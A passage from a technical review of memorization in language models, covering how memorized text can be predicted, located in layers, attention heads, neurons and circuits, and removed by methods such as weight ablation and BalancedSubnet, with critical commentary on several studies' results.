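To see how well these measurements separate memorized from unmemorized text, Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 128 sequences. Its features were the loss at a single checkpoint and five measurements from the decomposition: sensitivity, update size, self-alignment, alignment with other text, and alignment with weight decay. They split the sequences into six parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other five.

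| Features at step 10,000, 1B model | Accuracy | Correct out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and decomposition | 90.6% | 116 |
| Loss alone | 84.4% | 108 |
| Decomposition alone | 75.0% | 96 |

The decomposition added eight correct answers, a modest gain in such a small sample. The advantage was larger for the 6.9B model, where the combined features scored 88.3% and loss alone 77.3%, a difference of 14 sequences. Larger models predict even unmemorized text well, so a low loss is a weaker sign of whether they will memorize a sequence. In the 1B model, the combined features' accuracy peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000.

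Self-alignment was the strongest sign of memorization when the classifier used only the decomposition, but it added little once the classifier also had the loss. Sensitivity and alignment with other text and weight decay added more. The loss may therefore already contain most of the information in self-alignment.

An accuracy of 90.6% sounds high enough to be useful, but half of the sequences in this test were memorized. In ordinary training data, very few are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 sequences are memorized and that the classifier is wrong 9.4% of the time for both kinds:

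| | Flagged as memorized | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 memorized sequences | 91 | 9 |
| 9,900 other sequences | 931 | 8,969 |

Of the 1,022 flagged sequences, 91 are memorized, a precision of about 9%. Using loss alone would give about 5%. The counts from Prashanth and colleagues imply that the deduplicated 1B model memorized about 0.7% of its training sequences. At that rate, the precision of the combined features falls to about 6%.

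The classifier may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text than on the controls, since half of the controls have more than five copies and may be harder to rule out. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms but would miss more memorized sequences. However, for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of unmemorized sequences, which is too low a rate to measure reliably with 64 controls.

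Developers also cannot yet use the classifier to forecast memorization, because it is trained on labels that show which sequences the finished model memorized. A developer at step 10,000 does not have those labels and would have to train the classifier on another model. The study did not test whether a classifier trained on one model works on another.

Eichin and colleagues present the classifier as a check on their explanation rather than as an alternative to the corpus-wide forecasts by Biderman and colleagues. They consider calculating the decomposition for the whole training set infeasible, but suggest that developers might find substitutes that require less computation among the gradients that training already produces.

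### From layers to individual weights

Splitting the contributions by layer showed that memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where self-alignment was also highest. Most of the damage to recited sequences from other training text occurred in the first four of the 1B model's 16 layers.

Of the component types, MLPs contributed most to the self-alignment of memorized text, although the input embeddings contributed about as much for recollected sequences. MLPs hold two thirds of the model's weights outside the embedding tables, so they would probably contribute a lot anyway. But the number of weights cannot explain why they contributed only about half as much for the control sequences.

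Eichin and colleagues then tested whether they could stop the finished model from reproducing memorized text by setting selected weights to zero. Using the simulated updates up to a chosen checkpoint, they added up how much each weight had helped lower the loss on the 64 memorized sequences when the model trained on them. They then set the weights that had helped most to zero.

Ranking all the weights together put embedding weights in most of the top places. Removing these weights harmed predictions on control text as quickly as it reduced memorization. A large contribution during training therefore does not show that a weight stores memorized text.

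Leaving out the embeddings improved the results. Zeroing the top 0.02% of the remaining weights, ranked by scores from the first 2,000 steps, left close to zero extractable sequences in the 1B model. With scores from later in training, 0.002% was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on control sequences by less than 0.1, and only the largest broke the model. Similar ablations worked in the other models tested, up to 2.8B.

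The paper's main text calls these amounts percentages, but its appendix and figure captions show that they are fractions. The ablations therefore removed 0.02% and 0.002% of the eligible weights, or about 160,000 and 16,000 weights in the 1B model.

Most of the removed weights were in attention layers, even though the MLPs contributed more to self-alignment. Both can be true because many small contributions in the MLPs can add up to more than a few large ones in the attention layers. The layers where most of the learning takes place may not be the easiest place to interrupt recall.

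The updates from different recited sequences also aligned with each other. Until about step 20,000, much of this alignment came from attention in the lower layers, which suggested that the model used a shared mechanism to recall them. Eichin and colleagues looked for this mechanism by zeroing attention heads one at a time in the three attention layers with the highest alignment.

In the 1B model, removing the first head in the first layer left only five of the 32 recited sequences and one of the 32 recollected sequences extractable. The loss on control text rose by about 0.25, so the probability of a typical correct token fell by about 22%. Removing a single head had this effect in models up to 1B, similar to an earlier result with a small GPT-Neo model, but the search found no such head in models of 1.4B or more.

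These ablations may have removed less memorization than the strict test suggests, because a single wrong token makes a sequence fail. If every sequence was extractable beforehand and errors at different positions are independent, a token accuracy of about 94% would leave five of 32 sequences passing, and about 90% would leave one. The model may therefore have kept most of the wording. The head could also support language processing in general, which would explain why removing it makes ordinary text harder to predict.

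Eichin and colleagues recorded token accuracy after their weight ablations, but in their main results they report only the number of extractable sequences. They also used the same 64 memorized sequences to choose the weights and to measure success. Testing other memorized text would show whether the ablation disables recall in general or only damages recall of those sequences.

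## Locating memorized text in layers, attention heads and neurons

Most researchers who look for memorized text use only the finished model. They give it the start of a memorized passage, identify which layers, attention heads or neurons seem to matter for continuing it, and often switch those parts off to see which text the model can no longer reproduce. Eichin and colleagues instead used simulated training updates to choose which weights to switch off. Researchers disagree about whether memorization is local, partly because they test different claims about the parts they find.

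### Active, necessary and specific parts

A part of a network is active during recall if it responds strongly while the model reproduces a passage. It is necessary if the model cannot reproduce the passage without it. It is specific if switching it off stops the model from reproducing that passage but does not impair its output on other text.

To delete a single memorized passage by switching off parts of a model, a developer needs parts that are both necessary for reciting that passage and specific to it. A neuron that responds to legal wording will be active while the model recites a software license, but the model may be able to recite the license without it. The embedding table is necessary for reciting every passage, so switching it off would affect other passages too.

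Researchers can measure activity without changing the model. *Guess or Recall?*, for example, gives its classifiers the highest and the average attention across the heads of each Pythia layer. Such measurements can show which layers respond differently to different kinds of memorized text, but not whether the model needs those layers. To find that out, researchers have to remove or replace a part of the model. They also have to measure the damage to other text, including other memorized text, to learn whether the part is specific to one passage. If they check only ordinary prose, a part that the model needs for all recall will look specific to that passage.

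### The question in image classifiers

The question of where networks store memorized examples comes from research on image classifiers, where many researchers believed that networks memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) by giving 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing.

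They first reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier point in training. Resetting the last layers to a point before the network had learned the wrong labels had little effect on its memory of them. They also retrained single layers from scratch using only correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels.

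In a small network trained on the photo collection CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for an image until the predicted label changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. The neurons came from several layers, so memorization can depend on very few neurons even when it is spread across layers. These counts do not apply to language models, because changing one label is much easier than disrupting a long passage.

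They also trained networks in which each image had a few neurons of its own. Switching off all these neurons after training on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on mislabeled images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on correctly labeled images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the correctly labeled images that the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. Developers can therefore build some localization into a network, but this does not show where ordinary training puts memorized text.

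### Gradients and a rare-token head in GPT-Neo

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) searched for memorized text in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each, and counted how many tokens it got right before its first mistake. It reproduced all 50 remaining tokens of 442 passages, which they classed as memorized. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it got at most 10 tokens right before its first mistake.

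The search used gradient size, which assumes that the effect of a tiny change to a weight predicts the effect of removing it. This can fail because a weight may be essential even if changing it slightly makes no difference.

Stoehr and colleagues recorded the largest gradient in every component for 50 passages from each group. Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall, since the model already predicted them well, but the gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers. Partly memorized passages fell in between. The two groups may differ in how many copies they have or how much code they contain, because the researchers divided the passages only by how much of each the model reproduced.

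They then looked for weights they could change to reduce recall without affecting other text. To do this, they calculated gradients for an objective that raises the loss on memorized passages while keeping predictions on the comparison passages close to the original. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. Heads and layers are numbered from zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.

This head attends mainly to rare tokens. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prompt by how common they are in the corpus and added up the attention each rank received. The correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. However, they calculated this correlation across all the passages, so although the head is clearly active during recall, it seems to attend to rare tokens whether or not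 the model has memorized the text. When they swapped internal states between runs instead of measuring gradients, other components appeared more important.

The researchers also replaced prompt tokens one at a time with random ones. In one passage, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, reduced the number of correct tokens by 45. On average, though, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than non-memorized ones.

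Counting only up to the first mistake can exaggerate the damage to the model's recall. In one of the paper's examples, a sign-up notice from the magazine *The Nation*, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then continued with the memorized text. The passage scores zero even though the model recalled nearly all of it.

To check the gradients, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget memorized passages while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked better than changing all the weights, and changing a random 0.1% did not work. The high-gradient weights are therefore good places to intervene, but the passages aren't necessarily stored there. A large gradient only means that a small change to the weight has a large effect.

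### Five ways to score neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five other methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models. All five score MLP neurons and ignore attention heads.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes | Time for one passage in Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | How much the neuron adds to its layer's output | Large contributions matter most | 0.3 seconds |
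| Slimming | How much of the neuron a learned mask keeps | Neurons that are enough for recall are also necessary | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | The same, with a mask that is close to on or off | The same | 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients | The neuron's average effect as its layer is turned up from zero | Zero is a sensible "off" state | 43 minutes |
| Zero-out | The rise in loss when the neuron alone is switched off | Neurons matter independently | 8.5 hours |

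Activation size scores a neuron by the average of |h| × ‖v‖ over the continuation, where h is the strength of the neuron's response and ‖v‖ is the length of the weight vector through which it affects the layer's output. The score does not show whether the neuron makes the correct token more or less likely.

Integrated gradients measure that effect. The method scales all the activations in a layer from zero up to their normal values and averages the gradient of the correct token's probability, p, along the way:

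score of neuron i = hᵢ × average of ∂p/∂hᵢ as the layer goes from 0 to h

Averaging helps when a neuron has already had its full effect, since its gradient at the normal value may then be close to zero.

Zero-out switches off each neuron by itself and measures the rise in loss. Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 MLP neurons, so the method is slow. It also misses neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two neurons can supply the next word of a passage, so the loss is 0.1 with one or both active and 4.6 with neither. Switching off either one alone leaves the loss at 0.1, so both get a score of zero.

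Learned masks consider many neurons together. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the mask while the model's own weights stay fixed. For Slimming, the aim is to minimize:

loss on the passage + λ × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

The second term penalizes every neuron the mask keeps, with strength λ. Hard Concrete uses a different penalty and pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, which better matches a test in which neurons are either on or off.

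Masks can also miss interchangeable neurons. In the example above, the mask would keep one neuron and drop the other to avoid the extra penalty. Switching off only the kept neuron in the full model would then have no effect, because the other would still supply the word. The neurons a mask keeps are enough for recall, but preventing recall may require switching off others too.

### Planting text in known neurons

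Nobody knows where a model stores a passage it memorized in ordinary training, so there are no known locations against which to check these methods. Chang and colleagues created some by training selected neurons to memorize new text. They used 156 sentences that none of the models had seen, defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% per token.

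Each method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. The table shows the percentage of planted neurons each method found when it could select five times as many neurons as the researchers had planted.

| Method | 2.8B, 0.1% planted | 6.9B, 0.1% planted | 2.8B, 1% planted | 6.9B, 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7 | 82.3 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| Slimming | 73.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 66.5 |
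| Activation size | 52.5 | 59.5 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 27.2 |
| Zero-out | 26.6 | not run | 21.4 | not run |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The learned masks are clearly best. Chang and colleagues rank activation size last overall, but in these Pythia results it matches or beats integrated gradients and zero-out. Their ranking fits the smallest GPT-2 model better. When 0.1% of that model's neurons were planted, integrated gradients found 84.8% of them and activation size found 51.5%.

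Hard Concrete, the best method, still selects many neurons that hold none of the planted text. When it finds 82.3% of the neurons that do hold it in the 6.9B model, only about one in six of its selections is correct. When it can select only as many neurons as hold the text, it finds 46.4% of them.

Some of these apparent mistakes may accurately reflect which neurons the model uses. The test checks whether a method finds the weights that changed, but the model may also need unchanged neurons to use the planted information. Some of the planted neurons may contribute nothing, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Because they confined the new text to MLP neurons, the test does not measure how well the methods work on text that depends on attention heads.

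### Switching off the selected neurons

The second benchmark uses text that the models memorized during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each Pythia model, each with a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They counted near-perfect reproduction as memorization and removed highly repetitive passages. They tuned the methods on five passages and tested them on the rest. For each test passage, they switched off the selected neurons and measured token accuracy on that passage and on the other memorized passages.

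The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest.

| Method | Target, 2.8B | Other memorized text, 2.8B | Target, 6.9B | Other memorized text, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Zero-out | 25.9 | 2.5 | not run | not run |
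| Activation size | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete erased 57.7% of the target passage's memorized tokens, or about 28 of 48, by switching off roughly 2,500 neurons. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected ones contribute to recall. The model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens correctly, but it could probably have guessed some of these from context without having memorized the passage.

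The same neurons also matter for other memorized text. The fall of 14.7 points amounts to about seven tokens per passage, or around 3,500 tokens across some 500 other passages, compared with 28 tokens lost from the target. Perplexity on ordinary Pile text rose about 10%, from 5.24 to 5.76.

Integrated gradients do less damage to other text than Hard Concrete does, but they also erase less of the target, so it is fairer to compare settings that erase similar amounts. In the 6.9B model, switching off only 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowers accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on other memorized text, which is close to the result for integrated gradients at 0.5%. In the 2.8B model, however, integrated gradients do less damage when both methods erase the same amount.

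Switching off the neurons tied to one memorized passage often damages the model's memory of related text. Chang and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 XL, using 105 memorized passages that they sorted by hand. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way, and the methods for locating neurons failed to separate the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets.

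Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If the passages share neurons, no method can find a set that serves only one of them. Planting two related passages in separate neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If a method still confused the two sets, its imprecision would explain at least part of the confusion.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a single layer stores most of a passage. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off about 300 neurons, either all in one layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading them out erased more of the target passage, except when the single layer was near the bottom of the network. Switching off neurons there also badly damaged other memorized text. This resembles the result in image classifiers, where a small share of neurons, spread over many layers, accounts for much of the memorization.

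### Early layers or late layers

Stoehr and colleagues found a stronger memorization signal in lower layers, as did Eichin and colleagues in Pythia. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion. They tested Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and two GPT-Neo models on 15,000 memorized passages for each model family. They made each token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, which stopped that layer's heads from carrying information between positions.

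Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers greatly reduced exact reproduction of training text but barely affected most benchmark scores. The Pythia models showed the same effect, though it was weaker in larger ones. Bypassing attention in early layers made the models incoherent. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in later layers is mainly responsible for memorization, while the early layers provide general abilities.

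The experiment is good evidence that exact recall depends on later attention layers. It is weaker evidence about early layers, because a model that can no longer write coherent text cannot recite a passage either. The result would be the same even if the early layers held a great deal of memorized information.

Comparing recall with benchmark scores may exaggerate how specific the later layers are to memorization. A single wrong token makes a passage fail the exact-match test, but the same small loss of accuracy might not change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a more sensitive check, and bypassing later layers in GPT-Neo also raised it only a little. A comparison with matched, unmemorized passages would be more conclusive.

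Menta and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical argument that changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones. The argument gives only upper limits on the changes, so it does not prove that early changes are larger. It also assumes that each MLP uses the output of the attention heads in its layer, but Pythia's MLPs do not.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* examines individual attention heads in Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. The researchers replaced one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the memorized text changed. They listed the most important 20% of heads for each passage and compared the lists for different passages. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random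 lists would overlap by about 11%.

| Pythia model | Overlap within one type of text | Overlap between types of text | Heads important in over 90% of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 58% | 46% | 2 of 128 |
| 2.8B | 70% | 17% | 2 of 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 66% | 20% | 4 of 1,024 |
| 12B | 68% | 15% | 2 of 1,440 |

In the larger models, memorized code and memorized prose depend on largely different heads. The study suggests that the few heads important for nearly every type of text may serve memorization itself. But it scored heads only on memorized passages, so these heads may be just as important for text that isn't memorized, and the heads that matter for memorized code may matter for any code. The printed scoring formula is also reversed, giving the highest scores to heads whose removal changes the fewest tokens. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed,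 their lists contain the least important heads.

The widely shared heads were mostly in the early and middle layers of Pythia 12B, while OLMo 2 13B had more of them in later layers. Pythia models of different sizes, by contrast, had similar patterns, with an average similarity of nearly 0.9. A result from OLMo may therefore not apply to Pythia, even if both experiments are sound.

When the researchers in the study read off the model's predictions at each layer, the probability of the correct token rose sharply in later layers for both memorized and unmemorized text. They suggest that early layers retrieve the memorized information and later layers turn it into output. If so, interfering with either stage would stop recall, which could reconcile the evidence for early and late layers. This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' finding that recall depends on internal states spread across several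 tokens and layers.

### Circuits and loss curvature

Some researchers look for memorization in the connections between a model's parts instead of in the parts themselves. A circuit is a small set of connections that accounts for most of a behavior. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-Neo 125M using 4,047 perfectly memorized passages from Wikipedia. They shortened each prompt until the model was about to leave the memorized text. They then replaced the signals on selected connections with signals from a similar input that led to a different continuation.

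Lasy and colleagues found a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, for starting to recite memorized text, and one of 14 connections for continuing. Replacing the signals in the larger circuit also disrupted continuation, reducing the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit had much less control over the start of recitation. They suggest that a compact mechanism triggers recall, while the stored text itself is spread through the model.

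The 14-connection circuit may simply carry information about the last token, which the model needs to predict the next token in any text. The two inputs in that experiment differed only in their last token, such as "field" or "politician" after "is a Pakistani". If so, the circuit would be necessary for recall but not specific to it. This could also explain why replacing its signals disrupted memorized code, emails and web pages as well as Wikipedia text.

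Circuits also depend on what replaces the original signals. When Lasy and colleagues used zeros or average values instead of signals from a matched input, the circuits no longer accounted for the behavior. Such values can put a model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Chang and colleagues also set neurons to zero, so their experiments carry the same risk, but switching off random neurons had only a tiny effect, which suggests that this was not a large problem there.

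A part does not have to be a neuron or a head. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the MLP weight tables of OLMo-2 models into directions, each of which combines many weights. They ranked the directions by curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along them. To estimate it, they multiplied two quantities averaged over about 20 million tokens:

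curvature = strength of typical inputs along the direction × sensitivity of the loss to its output

Each memorized passage is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but these changes differ between passages. When curvature is averaged over many texts, it is therefore low for directions in the weights that matter to only a few passages and high for directions that matter to most text. In one layer of the 7B model, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

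Merullo and colleagues then removed low-curvature directions from three of the 7B model's later layers. The share of memorized passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, so exact recall depended on at least some of these directions. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on arithmetic and 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source text. The directions are more specific to memorization than a whole layer, but the model also uses them for other tasks that need precise information. Because the method works on averages, it separates memorized text in general from other text and does not isolate individual passages.

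Memorization appears more localized in image generators. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) examines diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The heads it identifies contain 61.4% of the neurons that an earlier method had linked to memorized images, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is due to chance, but both methods could still be finding parts that the model uses for many images.

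In language models, the results that tie memorization to the fewest components come from small networks. Lasy and colleagues and Stoehr and colleagues both studied a model with 125 million parameters. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found single attention heads whose removal stopped most recall, but only in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Bypassing one layer's attention also had less effect as models grew. Larger models may have more backup routes for recalling the same passage. If so, switching off one part at a time will make memorization look more spread out than it is. Researchers could test this in Pythia by switching off groups of heads together and using the same passages at every model size.

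## Removing memorized text from a trained model

A developer can reduce memorization by changing how a model is trained, by training the finished model further, or by switching off some of its weights. All three can stop a model from reproducing particular passages, but they differ in how much computation they need and how much they harm the model's other abilities.

### Three approaches

| Approach | What the developer needs | Main risks |
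|---|---|---|
| Regularize during training | Control of the training run and compute to tune it, but usually no list of target passages | Slower training, a weaker model, and text that the model memorizes anyway |
| Fine-tune afterwards | Corrected versions of the target text, or a large amount of other text, and compute to update all the weights | Lost abilities if the new text is narrow, high cost if it is broad |
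| Switch off weights | The target passages and, for the best methods, ordinary text to preserve | Damage to abilities that use the same weights, and little effect on other memorized text |

Regularization makes a model fit individual training examples less closely. Spectral norm regularization penalizes weight matrices that strongly amplify small changes in the input. Loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss in each batch, on the theory that a model is likely to memorize text that is hard to predict. That theory fits Pythia poorly because much of the text it memorizes is repetitive or easy to predict.

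### A comparison on small models

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 methods: three regularizers, three kinds of fine-tuning, and eleven ways of finding and removing neurons or weights. Testing all of them on a large model would have taken too much compute, so they built TinyMem, a set of transformers with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters. Some were trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia.

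The researchers altered a small part of the training data at random and repeated some of the altered passages up to 1,000 times. No general rule predicts the random changes, so a model that reproduces them must have memorized them. The table gives results for a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For the regularizers, it lists the time they added to training.

| Method | Altered passages reproduced | Perplexity on unseen text | Time |
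|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
| Spectral norm regularization | 16.5% | 57.6 | 40 minutes |
| Loss truncation | 12.9% | 57.3 | 3.3 hours |
| Fine-tuning on corrected passages | 0% | 74.8 | 5 seconds |
| Fine-tuning on the other training data | 0% | 51.7 | 1 hour |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 seconds |

Two of the regularizers barely reduced memorization. A third, which gives each example a few neurons of its own and drops them after training, stopped memorization but left the model unable to predict ordinary text. Maini and colleagues had used this technique with more success in image classifiers.

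Sakarvadia and colleagues reject fine-tuning because it is slow, even though fine-tuning on the other training data gave the best perplexity. Their fine-tuning procedure makes five passes over that data, which would take several times as much compute as Pythia's original training run. A developer could use a much smaller sample, but Sakarvadia and colleagues did not try this on Pythia.

### How BalancedSubnet works

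Sakarvadia and colleagues rank BalancedSubnet, one of five methods they introduced, as the best overall. It learns which weights to remove by trying out removals on memorized and ordinary text together:

1. Give every weight a random score, and decide what share of the weights to remove.
2. Mix the memorized passages with ordinary ones and take a batch.
3. Starting from the original model, set the weights with the highest scores to zero.
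4. Run this reduced model on the batch and measure its loss on both kinds of text.
5. Adjust the scores to improve the objective below, leaving the original weights unchanged.
6. Repeat with new batches, then permanently remove the weights with the highest final scores.

The objective, which the method tries to make as low as possible, is:

w × loss on ordinary text − (1 − w) × loss on memorized text

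The researchers tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for w, which sets how much the method protects ordinary text. A weight is either removed or kept, so a tiny change in its score usually makes no difference. Step 5 therefore calculates the gradient as if removal were gradual.

In an example with invented numbers and w = 0.7, one set of removals gives a loss of 5 on memorized text and 3.1 on ordinary text, so the objective is 0.7 × 3.1 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.67. Another set gives losses of 6 and 4, for an objective of 1.0. BalancedSubnet would select the first set because its objective is lower, and this set does less damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. Subnet, a simpler version that uses only the loss on memorized text, would select the second.

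The paper credits part of BalancedSubnet's success to ranking weights across the whole model, but its pseudocode ranks them within each layer. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

### Results on Pythia

For Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the 505 passages per model that Chang and colleagues had collected. Chang and colleagues had accepted near-perfect reproduction, so Sakarvadia and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which the model must produce the next 40 tokens exactly after seeing 32. The paper writes this as (n = 72, k = 32), where n is the combined length of the prompt and continuation and k is the length of the prompt. The 2.8B model met this standard for 270 passages and the 6.9B model for 451.

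The table shows the share of the 505 passages that each finished model still reproduced after the edit, the rise in perplexity on other Pile text, and the running time. Greedy removes weights one at a time, and Durable removes those with the largest gradients on memorized text. Hard Concrete, Slimming and activation size select whole neurons.

| Method | Memorized, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Time, 2.8B | Memorized, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Time, 6.9B |
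|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – | 89.3% | – | – |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | +44% | 18 s | 13.7% | +39% | 58 s |
| Slimming | 31.9% | +6% | 2 s | 58.0% | +3% | 6 s |
| Activation size | 8.9% | +27% | 8 s | 7.1% | +31% | 21 s |
| Greedy | 4.4% | +47% | 2.1 h | 1.4% | +78% | 10.1 h |
| Durable | 6.9% | +61% | 5 s | 6.1% | +70% | 10 s |
| Subnet | 9.9% | +37% | 173 s | 3.2% | +51% | 415 s |
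| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | +5% | 89 s | 6.5% | +17% | 233 s |

BalancedSubnet offers the best compromise between removing memorized text and preserving the model's other predictions. Several methods remove slightly more text but do far more damage to those predictions. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe BalancedSubnet's reductions in memorization as consistently near 100%, although they were 83% and 93% for the finished models. Editing checkpoints from steps 36,000, 72,000 and 108,000 gave similar results, so removal does not seem to become much harder as training continues.

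The comparison somewhat favors BalancedSubnet. The researchers tried 72 combinations of settings for it, 18 for Hard Concrete, five for activation size and one for Greedy, and chose each method's best run using the same two measures that the table reports. The running times cover only a single edit. If all 72 runs took as long as the best one, tuning BalancedSubnet on the 6.9B model would take almost five hours.

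BalancedSubnet and Subnet also removed far more weights than the other weight-based methods, about 2% to 10% of the total compared with less than 0.01% for most of the rest. In the 6.9B model, 2% is well over 100 million weights. Eichin and colleagues nearly stopped a 1B model from reproducing 64 passages by zeroing about 16,000 weights. With BalancedSubnet, the developer fixes the share of weights to remove in advance instead of searching for the smallest set that works, so its success is weak evidence of how many weights a memorized passage depends on.

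### Passages outside the target set

The Pythia results count all 505 passages, including those used to choose the weights, and do not show whether the edit affects other memorized text. Merullo and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2 7B, comparing BalancedSubnet with their own method, which removes directions in the weights that matter little to most text. They measured how often the model exactly reproduced passages from the training data and historical quotations that BalancedSubnet had not been given.

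| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Removing low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Whether the 60% is a failure depends on the developer's aim. A developer removing one person's emails would want the model to keep famous quotations, but one trying to stop all recitation would want those to disappear too. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) calls the broader aim "de-memorization" and distinguishes it from unlearning, which targets chosen examples. It also finds that the results of this kind of edit depend on the data used to calculate the curvature.

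Broad removal also has side effects. Besides weakening arithmetic, Merullo and colleagues' edit reduced the model's recall of facts, especially rare ones. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Models edited with BalancedSubnet mostly produced nonsense when given the start of a memorized passage. BalancedSubnet's objective rewards an ever higher loss on such text, whereas a model that had never trained on the passage would continue it in ordinary prose.

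BalancedSubnet may also be hard to reproduce. When Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) reran it on Pythia 6.9B in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, more than 84% of the passages stayed memorized, compared with 6.5% in the original study. The method has several settings to tune, which could explain the gap.

Their own method changes the model's internal state during text generation and leaves its weights unchanged. They first compare the target model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the passages, and look for tokens that the target model predicts much better. This advantage is concentrated at relatively few positions, with the top 10% accounting for 30% to 89% of the total across twelve combinations of models and datasets. The method then learns to recognize the internal states at positions where the advantage is large, and applies a correction only when it detects one.

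The correction reduced the memorized share in Pythia 6.9B to 7.0%, but perplexity rose by 50%, from 19.46 to 29.15. Since the weights don't change, anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the correction. The method is therefore better suited to a company that offers a model as an online service than to one that publishes the weights.

### The argument from shared weights

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that removing memorized text after training will always be difficult because ordinary training stores it in the same weights the model uses for language in general. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories and 100 more that each appeared 128 times. In a second version, they added random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They tried to remove the repeated text with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients.

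Both methods damaged the model more when removing natural stories than when removing random tokens. Integrated gradients removed the random tokens very effectively but was less effective on the stories.

Part of this difference may come from measuring removal by the rise in loss on the repeated text. A model can predict an ordinary story fairly well without having memorized it, so even perfect removal would raise the loss only to the level of an unseen story. Random tokens are unpredictable, so their loss can rise much further. But the choice of measure cannot explain the greater damage to the rest of the model, which makes that damage the stronger evidence for shared weights.

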